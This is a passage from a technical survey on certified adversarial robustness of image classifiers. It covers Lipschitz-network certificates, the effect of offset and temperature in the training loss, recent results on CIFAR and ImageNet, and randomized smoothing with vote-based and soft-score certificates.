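If the network has Lipschitz constant $K$, the network and map together have a constant of at most $L_s K$. The certificate computed from this product satisfies

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L_s K} \le \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,K},$$

and the right-hand side is the radius read directly off the logits. The map's constant has cancelled, so making the map sharper or smoother cannot help. The same proof works when a $p$-norm measures all the distances, because the factors of 2 cancel there as well.

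For the cat, dog and fox logits $(2,\ 1.5,\ 0)$ and a network with constant 1, the certificates are:

| Certificate computed from | Lead of cat over dog | Lipschitz constant of the map | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.5 | none needed | 0.354 |
| Sparsemax, $t = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.354 |
| Sparsemax, $t = 0.25$ | 1 | 4 | 0.177 |
| Softmax, $t = 1$ | 0.226 | 0.5 | 0.319 |
| Softmax, $t = 0.1$ | 0.987 | 5 | 0.140 |

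As noted earlier, sparsemax matches the logit certificate only when its temperature is at least as large as the gap.

### When a direct bound does better

The proof assumes that the certificate multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the network and the output map. Luo and colleagues state that the Lipschitz constant of a composed function is at most this product. It can be much smaller if the network is steep only where the map is flat.

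Suppose a network has one scalar input $x$ and two classes with logits $u/2$ and $-u/2$, so the first class leads by $u$. Let $u = x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and let $u$ change ten times as fast outside that range. The network's Lipschitz constant is then $10/\sqrt{2} \approx 7.07$. At $x = 1$ the logit gap is 1, which gives a certified radius of 0.1, although the decision boundary is at $x = 0$, a distance of 1 away.

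Sparsemax at temperature 1 has a constant output once the logit gap exceeds 1, so the steep part of the logits doesn't affect it. The probabilities are $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and constant outside that range. As a function of $x$, they have a Lipschitz constant of 0.707. The margin at $x = 1$ is 1, so the certified radius is $1/(1.414 \times 0.707) = 1$, ten times the radius from the logits. Multiplying the logits' Lipschitz constant of 7.07 by sparsemax's constant of 1 would give a radius of only 0.1.

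The same gain is possible without an output map. Any path from $x = 1$ to the boundary must cross the region where the gap is between 0 and 1, so bounding the slope of the logits in that region alone also gives a radius of 1. With or without the map, the hard part is proving the better bound for a large network.

A simpler improvement is to bound the differences between logits directly. If the last layer is linear, with a weight vector $w_i$ for each class, and the layers before it have Lipschitz constant 1, then the lead of class $a$'s logit over class $b$'s changes at a rate of at most $\|w_a - w_b\|$. This bound is never more than $\sqrt{2}$ times the last layer's Lipschitz constant, and it is smaller for classes with similar weights. Lai and colleagues likewise replace the general formula with a bound specific to their normalised last layer.

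### Offset and temperature in the training loss

An ordinary network can undo any temperature in its loss by scaling up its last layer. Béthune and colleagues prove that driving the log loss to zero forces an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant to infinity. In their handwritten-digit experiment, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. A network whose Lipschitz constant is held at 1 can't grow in this way, so the temperature has a lasting effect on what it learns.

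Tsuzuku and colleagues built a target radius into the loss by raising every logit except the correct one. Subtracting the same offset $u$ from the correct logit is equivalent, because softmax depends only on differences. Prach and Lampert added a temperature $t$:

$$\ell(z, y) = -t\,\log\,\text{softmax}_y\!\left(\frac{z - u\,e_y}{t}\right),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For a network with constant 1, an offset of $u = \sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ corresponds to a target radius of $\varepsilon$. They used $u = \sqrt{2}$, for a radius of 1, and $t = 1/4$.

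The $t$ in front cancels the $1/t$ in the usual gradient of the log loss, which leaves $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the softmax output in the formula. A training step therefore raises the correct logit with a force of $1 - p_y$. If only one rival is close and the correct class leads it by $g$ (negative when the network is wrong), this force is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp((g-u)/t)}.$$

The table gives its value for $u = \sqrt{2}$:

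| Lead of the correct class | $t = 1/16$ | $t = 1/4$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1.414 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

At a low temperature, the loss is almost the hinge loss, $\max(0,\ u - g)$. Images whose gap $g$ is below the target $u$ get the full gradient, and images above it get none. At $t = 4$, an image with a gap of 3 gets about two-thirds as much gradient as an image on the decision boundary. Because the network's slope is limited, widening a gap that is already large can reduce the gaps achievable on other images. A high temperature therefore favours large gaps on easy images over classifying hard images correctly.

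Béthune and colleagues analysed both extremes of temperature for two classes. (Their temperature multiplies the logits, so it is $1/t$ here.) As $t$ grows, the log loss becomes linear in the lead, and training maximises the average certificate, with wrong answers counted as negative. The network that achieves this maximum can be a very poor classifier. They prove that, for any error rate below 50%, there are two non-overlapping classes on which its error rate is higher.

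As $t$ approaches zero, training comes closer to maximising accuracy alone. Among the most accurate classifiers with Lipschitz constant 1, the one with the largest certificates outputs the signed distance to the decision boundary, so each certificate equals the true distance. Nobody can construct this classifier directly, because the best boundary is unknown.

On CIFAR-10, they trained small networks of 0.4 million weights with several losses. Changing each loss's settings produced a range of trade-offs, from high accuracy with little robustness to low accuracy with high robustness. With suitable settings, one of these networks reached 88.2% validation accuracy. They attribute part of Lipschitz networks' reputation for inaccuracy to the default temperature of 1. At low temperatures, however, the networks needed more training images before validation accuracy caught up with training accuracy.

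Prach and Lampert measured the same trade-off with certificates on CIFAR-10, using their smallest network. Each column is one setting of the loss, and all figures are percentages:

| Measure | $u = \sqrt{2}/16$, $t = 1/64$ | $u = \sqrt{2}/4$, $t = 1/16$ | $u = \sqrt{2}$, $t = 1/4$ | $u = 4\sqrt{2}$, $t = 1$ | $u = 16\sqrt{2}$, $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.8 | 77.4 | 70.4 | 59.8 | 48.2 |
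| Certified at 36/255 | 45.3 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 55.5 | 45.2 |
| Certified at 72/255 | 16.7 | 47.6 | 55.0 | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Certified at 108/255 | 3.3 | 33.0 | 47.9 | 46.5 | 39.4 |
| Certified at 1 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.2 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The offset and temperature change together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Multiplying both by $k$ is the same, apart from an overall factor, as dividing the logits by $k$, so the first setting is equivalent to training a network with Lipschitz constant 16 on the loss from the middle column. The best setting depends on the radius, but the largest offset is worse than the next largest on every measure.

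Brau and colleagues describe two other losses that incorporate the radius in different ways. GloRo adds a class, "abstain", whose logit is the runner-up's plus $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. An image has a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ exactly when "abstain" doesn't have the largest logit, so the ordinary log loss on the enlarged set of classes trains for certified accuracy. EMMA adjusts the offset for each image and each rival class, and requires the full radius only against the rival that is close.

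### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant doesn't have the capacity to give every training image a large gap. They prove a lower limit on the average margin loss, which is higher for networks with less capacity. Their logit annealing loss therefore reduces the force on images that already have a comfortable lead. It multiplies the loss above by a power of the remaining error:

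$$-t\,(1-p_y)^{\beta}\,\log p_y, \qquad t = 0.75,\quad u = 2,\quad \beta = 5.$$

Differentiating gives a force on the correct logit of

$$(1-p_y)^{\beta}\left[(1-p_y) - \beta\,p_y\log p_y\right].$$

With one close rival and a lead of 0.6, just enough for a certificate at 108/255, the extra factor raises the force from 0.87 to 1.08. At a lead of 2, it lowers the force from 0.50 to 0.07. The factor therefore increases the force a little for images with small leads and reduces it much more for those near the target.

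They tested the loss on their network, BRONet, with and without the annealing loss. The table shows certified accuracy in percent:

| Dataset and network size | 36/255, without | 36/255, with | 108/255, without | 108/255, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, medium | 68.9 | 69.7 | 42.7 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 70.2 | 70.6 | 43.0 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-100, large | 40.2 | 40.2 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 26.9 | 29.0 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
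| ImageNet | 36.4 | 37.6 | 17.5 | 19.6 |

The loss helps most on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-10 it lowers certified accuracy at the larger radius, as one might expect from a loss that stops widening large gaps early. On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues also added their changes one at a time to an older network, LiResNet. Together, the changes raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 16.9% to 19.6%, and the loss alone accounted for 1.8 of these 2.7 points.

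The annealing factor may not be the main reason. In a smaller network on CIFAR-100, replacing the plain log loss with the annealing loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 14.4% to 16.1%. But among networks of the same depth trained with different values of $\beta$, certified accuracy at this radius was highest at $\beta = 1$ (17.2%) and fell to 16.1% at $\beta = 7$. Most of the gain at this radius probably comes from the offset and temperature, although the paper reports no run with $\beta = 0$ to confirm this.

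In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to two billion weights. They update orthogonal matrices by multiplying them by small rotations, which keeps the matrices orthogonal without the compute-heavy formulas of earlier methods. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, they shift some channels of the image by one position, which preserves length exactly. The table compares their results with earlier ones, again in percent. "Generated images" means the training set included extra pictures from an image generator.

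| Dataset | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Prach and Lampert, large | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
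| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

Among networks trained without generated images, the one from 2022 still has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, by more than five points. Its offset and temperature favoured large radii, which left it with the lowest clean accuracy. Extra data helped more than any change of loss. Adding four million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at this radius by 12 points.

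On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii, setting the largest radius used in training to 1.5 times the test radius. With two billion weights, the network for radius 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. The network for radius 1 had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with a certified accuracy of 14.2% for the older LiResNet. Training the same architecture for the larger radius therefore lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

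They used the EMMA loss throughout and didn't compare it with other losses, so their results don't show how much the loss contributes. Network size clearly matters, since making a network of fixed depth four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 ImageNet classes.

A certificate from the logits can still greatly understate the true robustness. In one test on CIFAR-10, the medium BRONet had a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 108/255, while its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 62.6%. Its true accuracy against all possible attacks lies between the two figures. An output map can't narrow this gap through the product of constants, but a tighter bound on the logits could.

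The certificates also require the Lipschitz constant to be a true upper bound. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. They also cite Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on more images than that percentage allows. LipNeXt avoids the power method, but it trains with 16-bit numbers and approximate rotations, so rounding errors could also affect its constant. Hu and colleagues correct the matrices' drift from orthogonality by resetting each one to the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the data.

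## Smoothing hard votes

Most large networks have no known useful bound on their Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing doesn't need one, because it averages the network's output over many noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) average hard votes in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, so each noisy copy counts as one full vote for the class with the largest logit. Lecuyer and colleagues had proved the first guarantee for this kind of averaging, and Li and colleagues had proved a stronger one, but both guarantees gave smaller certified radii than necessary.

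Every output map that preserves the order of the logits produces the same hard votes, except when there are ties. The temperature or sparsity of a map added after training therefore does not affect the votes.

### From votes to a radius

The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network picks most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel value. If the top class wins a noisy copy with probability $p_1$ and the runner-up with probability $p_2$, the certified radius is

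$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

$\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $a$, and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. $\Phi^{-1}$ is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 1 at 0.841 and 2 at 0.977, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Since $p_2$ is at most $1-p_1$, and $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_1) = -\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$, replacing $p_2$ with $1-p_1$ gives the simpler radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$, which is never larger than the one that uses $p_2$.

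Nobody can compute $p_1$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification program of Cohen and colleagues estimates it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the candidate's votes.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_1$ that has at most a 0.001 chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate and the simpler radius. Otherwise abstain.

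The program needs new copies in the second step because a class that led the first batch may have been lucky there.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the 100,000 votes split into 80,000 for cat, 15,000 for dog and 5,000 for fox. The lower bound on $p_1$ is 0.796, which corresponds to a standard normal quantile of 0.828, so the certified radius is 0.414. If the vote shares were the exact probabilities, the simpler formula would give 0.421 and the full one 0.470. On a 32 by 32 colour image, the noise has a typical length of about 28, far larger than the perturbations it protects against.

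The simpler formula loses little when one rival takes nearly all the remaining votes, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical. It certifies nothing when the top class has less than half the votes. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, for example, only the full formula certifies a radius, which is 0.100. But the full formula needs bounds on several classes that all hold at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

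### The worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are two classes and an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$. The noisy copies now come from a Gaussian centred on $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. The certificate's only assumption about the network is that its cat region, the set of inputs it labels "cat", had probability $p_1$ before the shift. The formula comes from finding the lowest probability that region could have after the shift.

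The ratio of the new density to the old one at a point $z$ depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$, and it increases with that distance. If the cat region includes a patch far along $\delta$ and leaves out a patch less far along that had the same probability before the shift, swapping the two would keep $p_1$ the same and lower cat's probability after the shift. In the worst case no such swap remains, so the cat region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. This argument is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics.

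For the half-space to have probability $p_1$, its boundary must lie $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ from $x$. The shift moves the centre of the noise towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|$, which leaves cat with a probability of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. With $p_1 = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a shift of 0.2 leaves cat with at least 67% of the votes, and a shift of 0.421 could bring it down to 50%. With more classes, the runner-up's worst-case region is a half-space on the far side, and its probability rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_2) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Setting the two probabilities equal and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the full formula.

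The half-space also shows that the radius is tight. It describes a possible classifier with exactly these vote probabilities. A shift slightly longer than $R$ changes this classifier's smoothed label, so no method that uses only $p_1$ and $p_2$ can certify a larger radius.

A particular smoothed network may still be robust well beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single number as input, $\sigma = 1$, and a network that outputs "dog" between −0.67 and 0.67 and "cat" everywhere else. At 0, cat gets 50.3% of the votes, for a certified radius of 0.007. Yet cat's share is higher at every other point, so no perturbation can change the smoothed label. For a two-class linear classifier, by contrast, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

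### How averaging makes hardmax smooth

Hardmax has no finite Lipschitz constant, but averaging its output over noise gives a function that does. Suppose again that the input is a single number $x$ and the network votes for cat whenever $x > 0$. The vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, but cat's share of the votes under noise is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, a smooth curve. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to this share gives $x/\sigma$, a straight line with slope $1/\sigma$.

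Let $h$ be any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1, and let $\hat h(x)$ be its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ around $x$. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$.

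The proof starts from the slope of $\hat h$ in a direction $u$ of length 1, which is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x+\sigma X)\,(X\cdot u)\big],$$

where $X$ is standard Gaussian noise. Among functions with the same average $p$, the slope is greatest when $h$ is 1 where $X \cdot u$ is largest and 0 elsewhere, which is a half-space again. Its value is then $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ multiplies the slope by $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so the two densities cancel and leave $1/\sigma$.

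A perturbation $\delta$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ by at most $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_2)$ by at most the same amount, so the top class keeps its lead while $2\|\delta\|/\sigma$ is less than $\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)$. The certified radius is therefore this difference divided by $2/\sigma$, which is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, as in the basic certificate. The factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$ because the result bounds the change in each class separately, not jointly.

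Most of the benefit at high vote shares comes from $\Phi^{-1}$. The density $\varphi$ never exceeds 0.399, so the vote probabilities themselves have a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.399/\sigma$. (Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound with twice this constant.) Here are the radii for two classes with and without the rescaling:

| Probability of the top class | Radius from the plain probabilities | Radius after applying $\Phi^{-1}$ |
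|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.8 | 0.75σ | 0.84σ |
| 0.99 | 1.23σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.9999 | 1.25σ | 3.72σ |

The proof only requires $h$ to lie between 0 and 1, so $h$ can be a softmax or sparsemax probability instead of a vote. The same formula then certifies the averaged soft scores, with the two highest averages replacing $p_1$ and $p_2$.

Votes can reach the bottom rows of the table more easily than averaged soft scores can. Suppose a network picks cat on every noisy copy, each time with a softmax probability of 0.8. The averaged soft score is 0.8, which certifies a radius of 0.84σ. The vote probability is 1, so the formula puts no limit on the radius. Voting also needs only the network's label, so it works on a system that doesn't reveal its logits.

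### Clopper-Pearson and the ceiling on the radius

Votes also have a statistical advantage. Each noisy copy votes for cat with probability $p_1$, independently of the others, so the number of cat votes follows a binomial distribution regardless of the network's internals. Cohen and colleagues use this distribution to compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on $p_1$. If cat gets $k$ of $n$ votes, the bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more votes would have probability $\alpha$, the accepted risk that the bound exceeds $p_1$. With 80,000 of 100,000 votes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound is the 0.796 used above.

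If all $n$ votes agree, the probability of this outcome is $p^n$, and the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100,000 votes and a risk of 0.001 it is 0.999931, which certifies 3.81σ. No image can get a larger radius from this procedure, even if the network gives the same label to every possible input. The table shows how the ceiling depends on the number of votes, along with the radius for an image on which cat gets 80% of them:

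| Votes | Lower bound if unanimous | Ceiling on the radius | Radius with 80% of votes, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 0.42 |

Extra votes soon stop helping the image with 80% of its votes for one class, but they keep slowly raising the largest radius that can be certified. Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 votes, but by their formula it takes about 218,000.

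In their results, certified accuracy drops suddenly at the ceiling. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, the ceiling is a radius of 0.95, and certified accuracy fell from 25% at 0.75 to zero at 1.0.

A confidence interval that allows for any scores between 0 and 1 has to be wider. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard choice, subtracts 0.0059 from the average of 100,000 scores at the same risk of error. Even if every score were 1, the certified radius would be only 2.52σ.

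The Clopper-Pearson bound is still slightly looser than necessary. A count has only $n+1$ possible values, so the interval can't have exactly the stated risk for every $p$ (Voráček, 2024, *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*). When $p_1$ is above $\alpha^{1/n}$, for example, the bound never exceeds $p_1$, so the allowed risk goes unused. Voráček draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring bounds. This makes the risk exactly $\alpha$, and he proves that no valid interval for votes does better. With 100,000 unanimous votes the gain is small, as a draw of 0.5 raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

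### What votes cost

A vote records which class won but not by how much. A noisy copy of the input counts the same whether the logit for "cat" leads by 0.001 or by 10. If the lead is small on many copies, the count depends heavily on the random noise drawn.

Votes have the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have for a given mean. A score $h$ in this range satisfies $h^2 \le h$, so if its mean is $p$, its variance is at most $p - p^2$. Votes reach this limit because 0 and 1 equal their own squares. At $p = 0.8$ their variance is 0.16, which is a standard deviation of 0.4. Soft scores with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 would have a quarter of the sampling error when averaged over the same number of copies.

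The usual response to high variance is to draw more samples. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image and 15 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that speed takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, an RTX 2080 Ti. Current hardware would be faster, but each image would still need 100,000 runs.

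Predicting a label without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 votes per image, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet and was correct 65% of the time, with 12% abstentions. But an attacker can cause abstentions. In the cat example with $p_1 = 0.8$, a perturbation of 0.4 is inside the radius but could reduce cat's share to 51.7%, which 100 votes can't reliably distinguish from a tie. The certificate rules out a wrong label from the ideal smoothed classifier, but a prediction based on sampled votes can still abstain.

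Often the user only wants to know whether an image is robust at one fixed radius, which takes far fewer votes. But checking an ordinary confidence interval after every vote, and stopping when the answer looks good, raises the risk of error. Voráček avoids this with an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value of $p$, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if $p$ were the true probability. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000. If the gambler reaches 1,000, the program can reject that value of $p$, and it can check this after every vote without raising the risk of error.

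On CIFAR-10, this method needed an average of 531 votes to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues needed 1,976 and 4,623 at the same radii. The saving doesn't apply to finding the largest radius at which each image is robust, because the program stops once it has decided about the fixed radius.

Park and colleagues remove sampling from everyday use. They train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image, then subtract a safety allowance calibrated on held-out images. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of sampling with up to 10,000 votes, and the method saved as much computation as its training had used after about 100,000 images. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers only images drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images, which excludes attacked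 images. The certified ball also applies to the smoothed classifier, but the user receives the second network's label.

### Training and certified accuracy

The radius formula holds for any network, but it gives large radii only if the network classifies noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore train with the same noise they use for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply for networks trained only on clean images.

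A hard vote has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training can't increase the number of correct votes directly. Cohen and colleagues instead replace the vote with a softmax probability and minimise the standard log loss on noisy images. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the log probabilities is at most the log of the average probability, so reducing this loss raises a lower bound on the average probability.

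Salman and colleagues train on adversarial examples. They look for perturbations that lower the averaged softmax score of the correct class, because hard votes provide little gradient for an attack to follow, and then train on noisy versions of the perturbed images. They still certify with hard votes. Certified accuracy rose from 22% to 38% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1, and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

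The noise level $\sigma$ sets a trade-off between clean accuracy and certified radius that training can't remove. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, $\sigma = 0.25$ gave 77% accuracy on clean images and no certificates at radius 1. With $\sigma = 1$, clean accuracy fell to 47%, but 22% of images had correct certified labels at radius 1.

More recent work removes the noise before classifying. Carlini and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The certificate still holds, because the two networks together are just another function that casts votes. But the cleaned images differ from the originals, since the diffusion model misjudges some of the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise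 that makes the cleaned image hard to classify and train the classifier on those cases. These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet in percent, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues, classifier unchanged | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
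| Carlini and colleagues, classifier retrained | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so each of their figures has a standard error of up to 5 points. Some of the gaps between the last two rows could therefore be due to chance, but the improvement since 2019 is much too large to be. All four rows use hard votes and the same radius formula, so the gains come from better networks and training.

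At radius 1, smoothing's 64% is also far above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues certified on ImageNet with a Lipschitz network of two billion weights. Smoothing used fewer weights (552 million in the diffusion model and 87 million in the classifier), but it ran both networks 10,000 times per image, while the Lipschitz network runs once.

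## Smoothing soft scores to trade variance against margin

Averaging soft scores distinguishes a narrow win on a noisy copy of the input from a clear one, which counting hard votes does not. Delattre and colleagues make the fullest case for soft scores in their ICLR 2024 paper on the Lipschitz-variance-margin tradeoff. They argue that hard votes vary too much from copy to copy, that ordinary softmax scores lie too close together, and that a map between the two can certify a larger radius. Their method draws on several earlier certificates for averaged scores.

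### Earlier certificates for averaged scores

The first came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise, a small change to the image multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^a$ and adds at most $b$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the amount of noise. If a score lies between 0 and 1, its average over the noise obeys the same limits. The top class therefore stays the top class if its average score exceeds $e^{2a}$ times the runner-up's average plus $(1+e^a)b$.

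With two classes and an average score of 0.9 for the winning class, this guarantee certifies a radius of only about 0.39σ at the best choice of $a$ and $b$, whereas Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 1.28σ. Even so, Lecuyer and colleagues certified a full-size ImageNet network by putting a small noisy network in front of it. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.09 was 59%.

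*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) extended the sharper formula from votes to any outputs between 0 and 1. Levine and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a label. Averaging the raw saliency values gave useless guarantees because the values were too close together. Setting the largest values on each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 made the guarantees useful, but this is much like returning to votes.

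In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) aimed to certify a classifier's confidence as well as its label. They found that certified radii correlated very little with softmax scores on the networks of Cohen and colleagues. Many ImageNet images had a large radius but a low score.

Some randomized smoothing methods average the softmax scores over noisy copies of the input and bound how far this average can fall. The half-space argument gives one such bound, but it covers the worst case, in which the score is 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other, so it can be loose. Suppose every noisy copy gives cat a score of exactly 0.55. Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space, so the score must be 0.55 almost everywhere and no shift can change the average. Under the half-space bound, the average could still drop below 0.5 after a shift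 of 0.13σ.

Kumar and colleagues therefore use the whole distribution of scores. They choose levels $s_1 < s_2 < \dots$ and let $q_j$ be the share of noisy copies with a score of at least $s_j$. Each share behaves like a vote probability, so the half-space bound applies to it. With $s_0 = 0$, adding up the levels gives

$$\text{average score after a shift of length } R \;\ge\; \sum_j (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_j) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right).$$

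Suppose cat scores 0.9 on half the copies and 0.6 on the other half, for an average of 0.75. After a shift of 0.5σ, the bound is 0.569 if computed from the average alone and $0.6 + 0.3\,\Phi(-0.5) = 0.693$ if computed from the distribution of scores. Accounting for sampling error with 100,000 copies lowers these bounds slightly, to 0.562 and 0.677.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the second bound certified clearly more images at a given confidence. Kumar and colleagues also certified the average margin between the predicted class's score and the highest other score. For certifying the label alone, this margin worked slightly better than the average score. They note that these certificates don't make the confidence accurate. A network that assigns 95% confidence to a wrong label can still be certified to keep its confidence in that label high.

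### Variance and the confidence interval

Delattre and colleagues start from the error that sampling introduces. The more the score varies between noisy copies of the input, the more the certification procedure has to subtract from the estimated score to allow for that error.

They relate this variance to the Lipschitz constant through the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. If $h$ is the score of one class and $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

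$$\text{Var}[h(x+\delta)] \;\le\; \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla h(x+\delta)\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2L^2,$$

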